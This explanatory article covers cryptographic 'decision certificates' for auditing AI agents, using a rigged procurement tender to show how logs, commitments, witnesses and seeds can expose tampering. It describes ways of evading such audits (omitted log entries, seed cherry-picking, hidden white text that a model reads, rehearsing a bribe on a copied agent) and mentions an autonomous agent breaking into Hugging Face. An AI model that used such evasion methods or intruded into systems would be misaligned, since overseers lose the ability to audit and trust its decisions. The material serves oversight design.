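# Certificates for AI decisions: how a record of inputs, procedure and outcome can let others check that a decision was clean

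## What a decision certificate contains and why a digital agent could issue one

A decision certificate is a record that links a decision to the information and procedure used to make it, with evidence that applying the procedure to that information gave that result. It lets outsiders check the decision without trusting the party that made it. Certificates use techniques from cryptography and computer security to address a problem from public administration, where an official who has taken no bribe has almost no way to prove it.

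Suppose a city must award a contract to one of three bidders using a public scoring rule. Each bid can earn up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The price score is 60 times the lowest price offered, divided by the bid's own price. The evaluator awards the quality points after reading the bid.

| Bid | Price (millions) | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 57.07 | 34 | 91.07 |
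| B | 4.4 | 53.18 | 38 | 91.18 |
| C | 3.9 | 60.00 | 25 | 85.00 |

B wins by 0.11 points, although it is the most expensive of the three. If B had scored 37 points for quality instead of 38, its total would have been 90.18 and A would have won the contract.

Suppose A's director alleges that B paid for that one point. A human evaluator can open his bank statements and phone records, but these show only whether money passed through the channels that somebody thought to search. A job for a nephew or a promise for next year would not appear in them. To find out why he gave a 38, an investigator would want a list of everything he saw or heard in the weeks before the scoring, and no such list exists. She would also want to repeat the scoring with his mind as it was that morning, but without the dinner that B's salesman paid for, to see whether he still gave a 38. That would require copying his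 mind, which nobody can do. Asking him to score the bids again would tell her little, since he remembers the first time and knows what depends on the answer.

A human decision-maker may not know whether a dinner influenced his decision. Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) observed in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that, in cases of discrimination, the people who make a decision often understand its grounds little better than outsiders do. They argued that proof should become easier when an algorithm decides, because an investigator can examine the data it received and test how it responds to different inputs. Bribery is harder to prove in one respect, because an investigator of discrimination usually knows which attribute to look for, such as sex or race, whereas a bribe can take any form and may not appear in the data.

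### What changes when the evaluator is a program

Now suppose the city uses an AI purchasing agent. Ordinary code computes the price points, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, reads the bids and awards the quality points. Copying is no longer an obstacle, because what the model learned in training is stored in a file of numbers, its weights, which anyone who has the file can duplicate exactly. A tester can therefore start a copy that has no memory of the first scoring and give it the same bids. If one sentence in B's bid looks suspicious, she can delete it and run the model again.

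Repeating a decision takes more care than this suggests, because engineers have to build in repeatability beforehand. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, writing on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, described programs whose selections depend on the passing state of the machine, such as network usage or mouse movements. If nobody recorded that state, a reviewer could not confirm that the program picked the right winner, even with all the code published. Language models have a similar problem. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident research records, warns that the outputs of AI agents on present hardware do not repeat bit for bit. In a contest decided by one quality point, a small difference between runs can change the winner.

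A digital agent has only a partial advantage over a human official in listing its inputs. Everything that reaches a program comes through channels that somebody set up, and software can log every message on those channels. But the operator, who runs the agent and issues its certificates, controls the log and can be dishonest. People also chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which documents it would see, and a bribe to one of them can influence the decision without passing through the agent.

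In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement, and promised tenders entirely free of corruption. The avatar's speech to parliament emphasised that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward, as the Spanish newspaper El País reported in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Prosecutors have since put the director of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, under house arrest. They suspect that people in charge at the agency rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this, and its role in tenders was still unclear a year after the appointment. The case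 therefore doesn't test an AI evaluator, but it does show why a certificate is of little use if it rests on the word of the operator, who may have relatives and friends to favour even if the AI has none.

The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, in *Bribes for bias*, suspects that AI could make corruption worse, because manipulation is easier to hide when people cannot follow how a system gets from data to output, and because officials who act through a machine are more distant from the people they harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that designers can in principle make an AI decision-maker auditable, and that it can lack the personal biases that lead human officials into corruption. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the hopeful one holds only where someone has made the system auditable.

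### The definition and the three questions behind it

A decision certificate consists of the inputs of a case *x*, the decision procedure *f* and the output *y*, or short fingerprints of them, together with evidence that *y* = *f*(*x*). In the purchasing example, *x* holds the three bids and any other message that reached the agent. The procedure *f* includes everything else that determines the output: the model's weights, the instructions for judging quality, the code of the price formula, the settings, and the rule for drawing random numbers if the model uses any. The output *y* is the set of scores and the award to B.

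An observer, meaning anyone who checks the certificate without having to trust the operator, has to ask whether *x* is complete, whether *f* really ran, and whether the claim about conduct, here that no bribe influenced the award, follows from *x*, *f* and *y*. Good evidence on one of these questions does not help answer the other two.

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its contents, but it is complete only if it includes every input that reached the agent. Suppose B's salesman sent the agent a message offering a payment and the operator dropped that message from the log. Every remaining entry would be genuine, but nobody could use the record to check whether the offer influenced the decision. Inputs can also be withheld before they reach the agent. If a clerk who favours A holds back C's bid, the lowest remaining price becomes 4.1 million, A's total rises to 94.00 and B's to only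 93.91, and A wins. The quality scores are unchanged and the arithmetic is correct. No log kept at the agent can reveal this because C's bid never arrived there, so C would need its own receipt for the bid.

Recent designs check completeness separately. *ActiveEvidence* (2026) describes decision certificates for an agent that gathers evidence step by step under a controller, the program that selects each next action. A verifier checks that the decision agrees with the fixed controller, that the record is complete from a trusted checkpoint onwards, and that the record matches receipts from an independent monitor. The controller's own fingerprints cover only the first of these checks. *Notarized Agents* (2026) also addresses the weakness of self-produced records. Most monitoring of AI agents today runs inside the agent or on its operator's infrastructure, so an operator with bad incentives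 can rewrite the traces before anyone else sees them. The paper proposes that a party who was present but independent write the record, as a notary or witness would.

A record of *x*, *f* and *y* does not by itself show whether *f* really ran. The city may publish a model and its instructions and then run a different model, or an employee may type 38 into the file. The LessWrong post *How could AIs see each other's source code* describes the general problem. Sending someone a copy of your code is trivial, but it is harder to see how a running system could prove that it is running that code. One reply held that this is an empirical fact like any other, which an investigator might establish by attaching a debugger or a waveform reader to the processor. That works for an investigator in the same room, but observers of a city's tender need evidence they can check remotely: the result of running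 the procedure again, a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, or a signed statement from the hardware that did the work.

The proposal for nonrepudiable results defines a log in which each entry binds the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs of an action, and its place in the order of events, so that no party can later deny or change any of them without detection. The log covers the kinds of action the parties designated in advance, such as tool calls or messages. It guarantees what the log held at the time of the action, but not that running the inputs through the stated procedure gives those outputs.

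A decision can still be corrupt when the record is complete and the stated procedure did run. Suppose B's bid contains an offer of payment, and the model raises B's quality score from 37 to 38 because of it. Or suppose the bribe went to the employee who wrote the instructions, and he told the model to prize a regional service centre that only B has. In both cases the bribe worked, yet the equation *y* = *f*(*x*) holds exactly. To conclude from the certificate that "no bribe influenced this decision", an observer needs an exact meaning for that sentence and some knowledge of how *f* behaves on inputs other than the ones it received.

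Another approach is to try to certify the desired property directly. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes writing a policy as a formal condition, translating it into a system of polynomial equations, and accompanying an agent's action with a short cryptographic proof that the condition holds. An observer can then check the action without trusting the agent or repeating its work. This looks well suited to a condition such as "the contract goes to the bid with the highest total". It is much less clear what formula would express the absence of bribery, and Gabbay lists how to specify policies among the questions that a full implementation still has to answer.

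### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Almost every design for such certificates uses three cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is infeasible. The city can therefore put 64 digits in its certificate in place of a bid of several hundred pages. If someone later changes B's price from 4.4 to 4.3 million, the hash of the altered bid won't match the one in the certificate.

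If only the operator holds the hash, it can replace both the file and the hash. Other people therefore need to receive the hash before the operator has a reason to cheat.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, like a sealed envelope on a table in plain view. It is binding, in that the party who made it cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, in that nobody else can learn the data from it beforehand. A bare hash is binding but often fails to hide. Suppose B publishes the hash of its price before the bids are opened. A rival who guesses that the price is a round number of thousands between 3 and 5 million has 2,001 candidates to hash, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second, and if the guess is right, one of them will match. So B first draws a long random number *r* and publishes the hash of *r* and the price together. Without *r*,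 the rival cannot test any guesses. On opening day B reveals *r* and its price of 4.4 million, and everyone can recompute the hash. B cannot claim to have bid 4.0 million, since it would need another random number that produces the same hash with that price.

The city can do the same with its procedure by committing to the model and the instructions before any bid arrives and keeping them private. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) presents a design for automated public decisions based on such commitments.

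A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The city signs the line "B wins with 91.18 points" with its secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm the signature. If someone changes B to A, the check fails. The city also cannot easily disown the line later, because nobody without the secret key could have produced the signature. A draft specification of August 2026 applies this to AI agents. A developer submitted it to the IETF (2026), the body behind many internet standards. Whenever an agent requests access to a tool or resource, the system issues a signed receipt that records the decision maker's identity, the request, the result under the access policy and the time.

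These tools stop an agent from changing its account later, but they don't make the account true. A signature on a false record verifies just as well as one on an honest record, and a commitment to a corrupt procedure is still binding. *ActiveEvidence* shows how to combine the tools. Before each step, the controller commits to hashes of its current state, of the actions open to it and of its own parameters, along with the action it has selected and the fingerprint of the previous certificate. Anyone who rewrites an early step therefore has to rewrite every later one as well.

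### Earlier writing

Some of the thinking behind certificates predates today's AI agents and comes from work on digital minds. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software models of human brains detailed enough to do a person's work. An owner could save such a mind at one moment, put copies of it through staged situations and observe the software directly to learn where its loyalties lay. The paper also sketches treaty inspectors for states that distrust each other. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All parties would jointly examine what the inspectors see and hear, and the inspectors' messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The open program, the shared feeds and the public messages correspond fairly closely to *f*, *x* and *y*. The proposal is for enforcing treaties, though,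 and does not mention bribery.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) described a digital inspector with full access to private computers that reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories of the search. Its source code could be open so that everyone concerned could verify how it works. They also warned that if two rivals build an enforcement program together, the less skilled one may miss a "Trojan horse", a hidden function that the other has slipped in.

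In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an attacker who saves a snapshot of a digital person and tries a billion different inputs on it until one produces the response he wants. A briber with a copy of a purchasing agent could rehearse his offer in the same way, using the replay that lets an auditor test a decision. Christiano's defence begins by scrambling the person's code so that others can run it but cannot read or alter it. He reckoned that this slows a program down by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. A small piece of tamper-resistant hardware then signs each input together with a counter that goes up by one every time, and the scrambled program refuses any input without the right signature and number. Christiano wanted this to keep a person on a single timeline, but the counter would also help an observer check that a record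 is complete, because a missing input would leave a gap in the numbers.

The usual reference in AI governance is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Brundage, Avin and a large group of colleagues from companies, universities and institutes. They argued that published ethics principles gave outsiders no way to hold developers to them. They called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, a deliberately looser standard than mathematical proof. One of their ten recommendations is that standards bodies work out audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, so that a regulator could, for instance, trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. Their claims mostly concern how a company builds its systems and how those systems behave in general, while a decision certificate applies the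 same demand to a single decision. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified, and the claim that nobody was bribed may well be one of them.

The idea of using such certificates against bribery seems to have no clear first author. *Tackling Corruption With Agents & ICT* (2017) was early in asking whether a service can be corrupt if the agent that delivers it is not human. It answered yes, because corruption shows in different outcomes, costs or delays for two similar requests, whatever sort of agent handles them. The paper deals with corruption in general and proposes no certificate. It also concedes that its method fails for a request that comes only once, as is often the case with large public contracts, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the evaluator is software, a tester can create that comparison by submitting the request again to an identical copy,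 with the suspected favour removed.

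## Recording the inputs so that nothing can be altered or left out

The purchasing agent's inputs include more than the three bids. While scoring the bids, it may look up B's past contracts in a company register, open a web page about B's service centre, read notes it saved during an earlier tender, check the time and draw random numbers. Any of these can change a quality score, so the record *x* must include all of them.

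The record must contain the bids byte for byte as the agent received them, because a PDF can contain white text on a white page, which a language model reads like any other text but a clerk with a printout never sees. The record must also include every message to the agent, whoever sent it. A city employee who writes "look at B's service plan again" gives the agent an input, just as B's salesman does. When the agent looks something up in the company register, the record must include the result as well as the query, because the same query may return a different result next month. The same applies to web pages, and a website can also show an AI agent a different page from the one everyone else sees.

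The record has to include the agent's stored memory as it stood when the case began, because memory carries old inputs into new cases. Suppose the salesman made his offer during a tender in March and the agent saved a note about it. That note can raise a score in June, even though nobody sent the agent anything improper that month.

To repeat a decision, an auditor also needs the clock readings and random numbers the agent used, even though no one sent them to it. An agent that rejects late bids has to check the clock. A language model usually picks each word by a random draw from several likely ones, so the same bid may get 38 points with one set of draws and 37 with another. If the log leaves out the draws, an auditor who gets 37 when the recorded score is 38 can't tell whether the difference comes from fraud or from different draws.

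In *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues built this kind of recording for ordinary software. The software runs inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. The virtual machine logs every message that enters or leaves, and whatever else an auditor needs to replay the run exactly. The auditor can then check whether the software behaved as intended.

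Nobody has to publish all this material. The log can hold hashes while the operator keeps the files for an auditor, within the legal limits on storing personal data. Someone must keep the files because an auditor can use a hash to confirm that a file is the right one, but can't use it to recover a lost file.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose the log of the tender has four entries: A's bid, B's bid, C's bid and a message from B's salesman. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. *halo-record*, a free package by Brian Kuan, logs what AI agents do in this way. Its first entry has 64 zeros in place of an earlier hash. The package writes the entry in a standard form, so that a stray space cannot change the result, and hashes it with SHA-256. It copies that hash into the second entry, hashes the second entry, and so on. If someone later changes B's price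 in the second entry, the hash stored in the third no longer matches. Correcting that hash changes the third entry, so the hash stored in the fourth no longer matches either. The hash of the last entry, called the head, therefore fixes the content and order of the whole log.

Checking a chain can take a lot of data. To confirm that its bid is in the log, C needs every record from its own up to the head. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, reduces this to a few hashes. If L1 to L4 are the hashes of the four entries, the log hashes L1 and L2 together to get P, L3 and L4 to get Q, and P and Q to get the root, R4.

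```
          R4
        /    \
       P      Q
      / \    / \
    L1  L2  L3  L4
```

Changing any entry changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies that the log puts a byte with value 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a cheat could present L3 followed by L4 as a single entry, because together they would hash to Q.

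To check its bid, C computes L3 from its own file and gets L4 and P from the log. It hashes L3 with L4 to get Q, hashes P with Q, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the bid is in the log, and C has seen two hashes but none of its rivals' bids. C could still test guesses against L4, so each entry should include a random number, as a commitment does. When the log doubles, this inclusion proof grows by one hash.

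A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. When the log had three entries, its root R3 was the hash of P and L3. To show that the four-entry log still contains those three, the log supplies P, L3 and L4. The observer recomputes R3 from P and L3, and then R4 from all three hashes. If both match the roots published at the time, the first three entries are unchanged. When a fifth entry arrives, the new root is the hash of R4 and L5, so an observer who already has R4 needs only L5.

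### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. These differ from decision certificates. A website certificate is a file, signed by a certification authority, that assures a browser it has reached the right site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack led to the public logs, which are meant to expose false certificates after they are issued, not to prevent them.

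An authority submits a new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the failure is evidence against the log. Google's Chrome browser accepts a certificate only with timestamps from logs run by at least two different operators. An authority can still keep a false certificate out of the logs, but then Chrome will refuse it.

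The system can handle far more entries than any city's tenders would produce. Many logs now hold over two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck's newsletter, and an inclusion proof in a log of that size takes about 31 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. A log of the newest design costs around $10,000 a year to run. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026 and write only to the new kind.

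Bidders could use such a log to guard against a clerk who holds back a bid. C would submit a commitment to its bid and keep the signed timestamp. If C's bid was then missing from the agent's inputs, C could show that it had entered in time.

Somebody still has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without asking the company. Fina said they were internal tests. It had entered them in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, even though it sells a service that monitors those logs for its customers. Cloudflare's own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and the company had not switched the alerts on for all its domains because there were too many to review. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most programs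 that connect to 1.1.1.1 are not browsers and do not require certificates to be logged, so an authority with something to hide could have skipped the logs.

### Leaving an entry out

Suppose the city's operator deletes the fourth entry, the salesman's message, and publishes R3 as the final root. The inclusion proofs for all three bids still work. In a hash chain, the operator could also delete an entry from the middle and quickly recompute every later hash. In both cases the shortened log is internally consistent, so checking its links can't reveal that an entry is missing.

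The documentation of *halo-record* concedes this but maintains that a chain held by the operator at least proves that nobody edited it. When Kuan presented the package on the forum Hacker News, a reader asked why the operator couldn't edit an entry and then recompute the rest of the chain. The operator can do this, and Kuan, writing as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, agreed that the protection depends on publishing the log's fingerprints on a schedule. A chain that has never been shared outside the operator's control can't prove that the operator didn't edit or omit entries.

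Logs also go missing when no operator is trying to hide anything. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Kuan said in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that the company could recover only some of the agent's logs.

Running the decision again can help expose a missing input. If the salesman's message raised B's score from 37 to 38 and the operator deleted it, the procedure should give 37 on the remaining inputs, and the auditor will see that this doesn't match the award. But this works only if runs repeat exactly and the operator couldn't choose the random numbers. An operator who can choose them may try one set after another until the shortened record also gives 38.

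### Outside witnesses

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores a checkpoint, which consists of the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. It doesn't need to see the entries. Suppose a witness stored "four entries, R4" at noon. If the operator presents a log of three entries that evening, neither the count nor the hash will match the checkpoint. But if the operator had already deleted an entry at 11:55, the witness would have stored "three entries, R3" and would confirm the shortened log. More frequent checkpoints leave the operator less time to delete an entry undetected, but they can't reveal a message that the operator never logged.

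*halo-record* overstates what a witness can do when it offers one as its answer to incompleteness. A witness can show that the log has lost nothing since the last checkpoint, but it cannot detect an operator who never writes a record at all, a case that the package includes in its own description of the problem.

Witnesses also make it harder for a dishonest public log to show one tree to the auditor and another to the bidders, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues accept that, until this problem is solved, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Several witnesses can each check that a new root extends the last one they saw before signing it. If observers accept only roots that all the witnesses have signed, the log can't maintain two versions without every witness's help. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists public witnesses that the company runs as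 a courtesy to developers of such logs.

The observer has to trust that at least one witness is independent of the operator. It is not obvious who that would be for AI agents. Kuan hopes to fund his project by hosting a witness, and one reader on Hacker News thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation ran one. Kuan pointed out that a customer would notice if the operator failed to send a checkpoint. He conceded that operators will use a witness only if customers or regulators demand it.

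### A monitor on every channel

To catch inputs that an operator would leave out of its log, a separate party has to record them as they arrive. *ActiveEvidence* does this for an agent that answers questions about images and pays for each image it looks at. A program called the acquisition monitor relays every request for an image and records the response and its cost. It also stores a fingerprint of the finished log outside the system before anyone reveals the correct answers. The design assumes that the agent's own account of what it looked at may be incomplete. Observers have to trust the monitor, the interface that measures costs and the store that holds the fingerprints.

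The researchers tampered with 2,000 valid logs in ten ways, and their verifier caught 96.7 percent of the changes. In a harder test, they rebuilt the whole chain after the log was final. The verifier rejected 189 of 200 such forgeries, accepted seven and reached no verdict on four. Five of the seven changed a reported result. Comparing two hashes does not fail that often, so the fault presumably lies in the software that decides what to compare. All these tests assume that the monitor and the store are honest.

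The monitor covers requests for images, but a purchasing agent also receives emails, files and database records. A web server run by an accomplice could also send information through the timing of its answers, with one second meaning "no" and three meaning "yes". A log that holds only the text of the answers would not capture the signal. *ActiveEvidence* includes tests for leaks through error messages, stored copies and response times.

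It is also hard to decide where to put the recorder. Kuan runs his inside the agent's program because a relay outside it cannot detect when the program reads a database or writes a file. But the operator controls a recorder inside the program and can switch it off. Protected hardware that signs for the recorder can reduce this problem, but the observer then has to trust the hardware's maker.

### Numbers from the sender

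Senders can also make missing messages detectable. A 2010 IETF specification (Kelsey et al.) describes how to do this for the routine status messages that computers send. The sender regularly issues a signed block listing the hashes of its recent messages in order. If a message is missing, its hash in the block will match none of the messages received, although the loss of the most recent message can be detected only when the next block arrives.

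Having senders number their messages protects honest bidders much better than it exposes bribes, because the observer has to trust the sender. C wants its bid in the log and will complain about a gap. B's salesman would like his message to be left out, so he has no reason to number it. Numbering constrains him only if the agent accepts only messages that carry a signature and the next number, as in Christiano's design for digital people. The observer then also has to trust whatever enforces that rule.

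The April version of *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft proposed to the IETF for AI agents, requires each signed receipt to carry a time but not a sequence number. Linking receipts in a chain is optional, and so is entering them in Rekor, a public log under the Linux Foundation, to prove that they existed by a certain date. For privacy, the draft forbids putting prompts or tool arguments in a receipt, although it allows a hash of a tool's input or output. A valid receipt therefore shows that the holder of a certain key recorded "allow" or "deny" for a certain tool, but not what the agent read or whether other requests went without a receipt.

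*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a competing draft, instead makes the hash chain compulsory and signatures optional. Without a signature, the operator can later deny having written the log.

### Taps on the cable

A physical tap records inputs outside the operator's software. On an optical fibre, a passive splitter sends part of the light to a second device, which receives the same bits as the agent's machine. The device hashes the traffic and passes only the hashes to the observer, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the observer picks stretches of the traffic at random, and the operator has to produce data that match the hashes. Telephone companies and stock exchanges already use taps for other kinds of monitoring.

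Most network traffic is encrypted, so the hashes are of encrypted data, and an auditor can't read any of it until the operator hands over the keys. A tap also misses anything that was on the machine before it was installed, and anything that arrives later on a memory stick or through an undisclosed cable. The observer therefore has to trust the maker of the tap and the people who inspect the building. That may be reasonable for two governments monitoring an arms agreement, but it would be a lot to ask of a city buying buses.

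### Complete but false

Suppose B forges a letter from a satisfied customer and pays for fifty glowing reviews of its service centre. The agent reads them and awards B 38 points. A perfect log will contain the letter and the reviews exactly as they arrived, but the score will still be based on lies. *arcaeon ledger*, another package for agent logs, warns that a hash chain preserves something a language model made up as faithfully as it preserves a fact.

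Inputs are harder to forge when their sources sign them. If the customer signs the letter with a secret key, the agent can check the signature before reading the letter, and an observer can check it again years later. The public key used for checking has to come from somewhere other than the letter. Farley forbids verifiers from relying on a key that arrives inside the receipt, because anyone who can forge the receipt can put their own key in it. He considers such a signature worse than none because it gives false assurance. A public test of an earlier draft exposed this gap.

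Many sources don't provide a signature that others can check later. The encryption between a browser and a website lets the browser check that a page is genuine while the connection is open. But both ends share the same keys, so the operator who fetched the page could later make up a different one and encrypt it just as convincingly. An outsider can't tell the real page from the fake unless the website also signs its pages or an independent party takes part in the connection.

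Even a valid signature shows only which key made it. The hackers who broke into DigiNotar produced valid signatures with stolen keys, and Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 had valid signatures although nobody had checked who controlled the address. A company can also reuse an honest reference from years ago, when its service was better, so the agent needs to check the date as well as the name. If B fills its service centre with borrowed staff on the day of an inspection, the inspector may sign a false report in good faith.

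## Fixing the procedure in advance and making it repeatable

Even with a complete record of the bids, the operator can influence who wins by choosing how to score them. Suppose a city employee who favours B waits until the bids are open and then tries different instructions for judging quality. "Reward experience" gives B 36 points, "reward local service" gives 37, and "reward local service and fast repairs" gives 38. He keeps the last version and files it as the procedure. The record contains all three bids, the model did run on those instructions, and anyone who repeats the scoring will get 38 for B.

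To rule this out, the city has to commit to its procedure before it can see any bid, and later open the commitment to the bidders or an auditor. This protects what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow announced rules, applied consistently in each case. Companies could do the same for a model they want to keep secret. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing language-model services, the provider commits to its model when it starts the service.

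The city must also make only one commitment per tender and publish it where everyone can check that there is only one. Otherwise the employee could publish ten hashes, wait for the bids, and reveal the instructions that favor B. A commitment also doesn't help if he rigged the instructions before the city committed to them.

### What the commitment has to cover

| Part of the procedure | How a change could alter a score |
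|---|---|
| Weights, in the exact form that runs | Storing the numbers with fewer digits changes the model's outputs |
| Instructions and the template around them | The model reads different text |
| Program code | It may present the bids in another order or extract the score differently |
| Sampling settings and the rule for the seed | The model picks different words |
| Numerical precision and software versions | The same sums come out slightly different |
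| Type of chip and how many share the work | As above |
| Number of requests processed together | As above |

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) worked out what an inspector would need to repeat a language model's computation down to the last bit. Repeated runs matched exactly when the chip type, weights, software, division of work and batch size were all fixed, except with some compressed models. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 of CUDA, the software layer for NVIDIA's chips, to version 12.1, the model's internal values shifted by 1 to 5 percent. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the chip tested. An operator therefore can't tell from the version number whether an update is harmless.

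Templates can hide inputs. For example, the standard template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that when a series of tests ran past midnight, the date change made the answers diverge for up to 37.6 percent of the prompts. They at first risked mistaking this for a hardware effect. A city using such a model should fix the date in its commitment or log it as an input.

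Some software also tunes itself by timing several methods of doing the same multiplication and keeping the fastest, but the methods can round differently. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the same chip, the selected method changed in one case out of nine. The engine in *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running only configurations that its designers fixed beforehand.

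Procedures still have to change, since software needs security fixes and better models come out. An update is harmless if nobody could have chosen it after seeing the bids. The city can publish a commitment to each new version with a starting date, and evaluate each tender with the version in force when that tender opened. It must also keep the old weights and software, because an auditor may want to repeat a decision years later. If a serious flaw turns up after the bids are opened, the safest course is to commit to a repaired procedure and invite new bids.

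This is harder for a city that rents its model from a provider. The provider may retire the old version. It may also change the file behind a version name, so a name is a weaker commitment than a hash.

### Running it until the answer suits

The operator can also influence the decision through the randomness in a language model's output. The model randomly draws tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones.

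Suppose the purchasing agent gives B 38 quality points in 20 percent of its runs and 37 in the rest. An operator who favours B can run the agent repeatedly in private and keep a run that gives 38. The chance of getting at least one such run is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent, in ten runs and almost 99 percent in twenty. The certificate for the run he keeps would still be accurate in every detail.

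A program computes all its "random" draws from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same draws, so the operator can influence them only by choosing the seed. The committed procedure can prevent this by requiring that the seed come from a source outside the operator's control.

One such source is a public randomness beacon. Members of the League of Entropy jointly run the drand network, which publishes a new random value every three seconds on one of its channels. Many computers produce each value together, and nobody can predict or choose it unless a threshold number of them collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses this beacon to stop companies from cherry-picking the data they show to auditors. A company registers hashes of all its data with several independent servers, and the value the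 beacon publishes two rounds later determines which items the company must reveal.

A tender could follow the same order. The city commits to its procedure, the bidders submit their bids, and the first beacon value after the deadline, hashed together with the tender's number, becomes the seed. The bids must come before the seed, because a bidder who knew both the seed and the model could privately reword his bid until it scored 38.

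The parties can also make a seed themselves. Suppose the city and the three bidders each pick a number from 0 to 99, publish commitments to their numbers, and then reveal them. If the numbers are 17, 82, 45 and 60, they add up to 204, and the last two digits, 04, are the seed. As long as one party picked at random and kept the number secret, all hundred seeds are equally likely, even if the other three conspired. A real scheme would use far larger numbers. The weakness is that the last party to reveal can work out the seed before anyone else and refuse to reveal its number if it doesn't like the result. The city could exclude a bidder who refuses, but that would hardly deter a bidder who is about to lose. A beacon avoids this problem because no bidder takes part in it.

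Even with a beacon, the operator might look at the result, claim there was a crash and ask for a new seed. Karamuk and colleagues calculated how much such repeats help a company that hides ten bad items among a thousand and must reveal a tenth of the thousand. With one draw, the company escapes detection 35 percent of the time. If it can draw five times and show only the best result, it escapes 88 percent of the time. Their defence is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand and have each server accept only one registration under that name. Afterwards the auditor asks the servers directly what the company registered, so it can't hide a draw it disliked. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest, but a genuine failure at any one of them makes the whole audit fail.

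For a tender, the matching rule is that each tender number gets one seed and the first run counts. If the machine crashes, the operator restarts the run with the same seed. This helps only if the restarted run gives the same output. Otherwise the operator can keep claiming crashes and restarting until B gets its point.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

In practice, the same prompt can give different answers even with the temperature set to zero, where the model always takes the most likely token and makes no random draws.

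The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Computers store most fractions and large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

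Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for every token. The small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1 percent of positions, the most likely token was at most about 10 percent more likely than the second. In the usual number format, switching to another type of chip typically changed the gap between the two by more than half that much. Once one token changes, everything after it can change, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before.

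The order of addition can change on a single machine because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for a batch of three than for a batch of thirty. The purchasing agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was that morning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that batching is usually the cause. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel cores, which might finish in a different order each time, but repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

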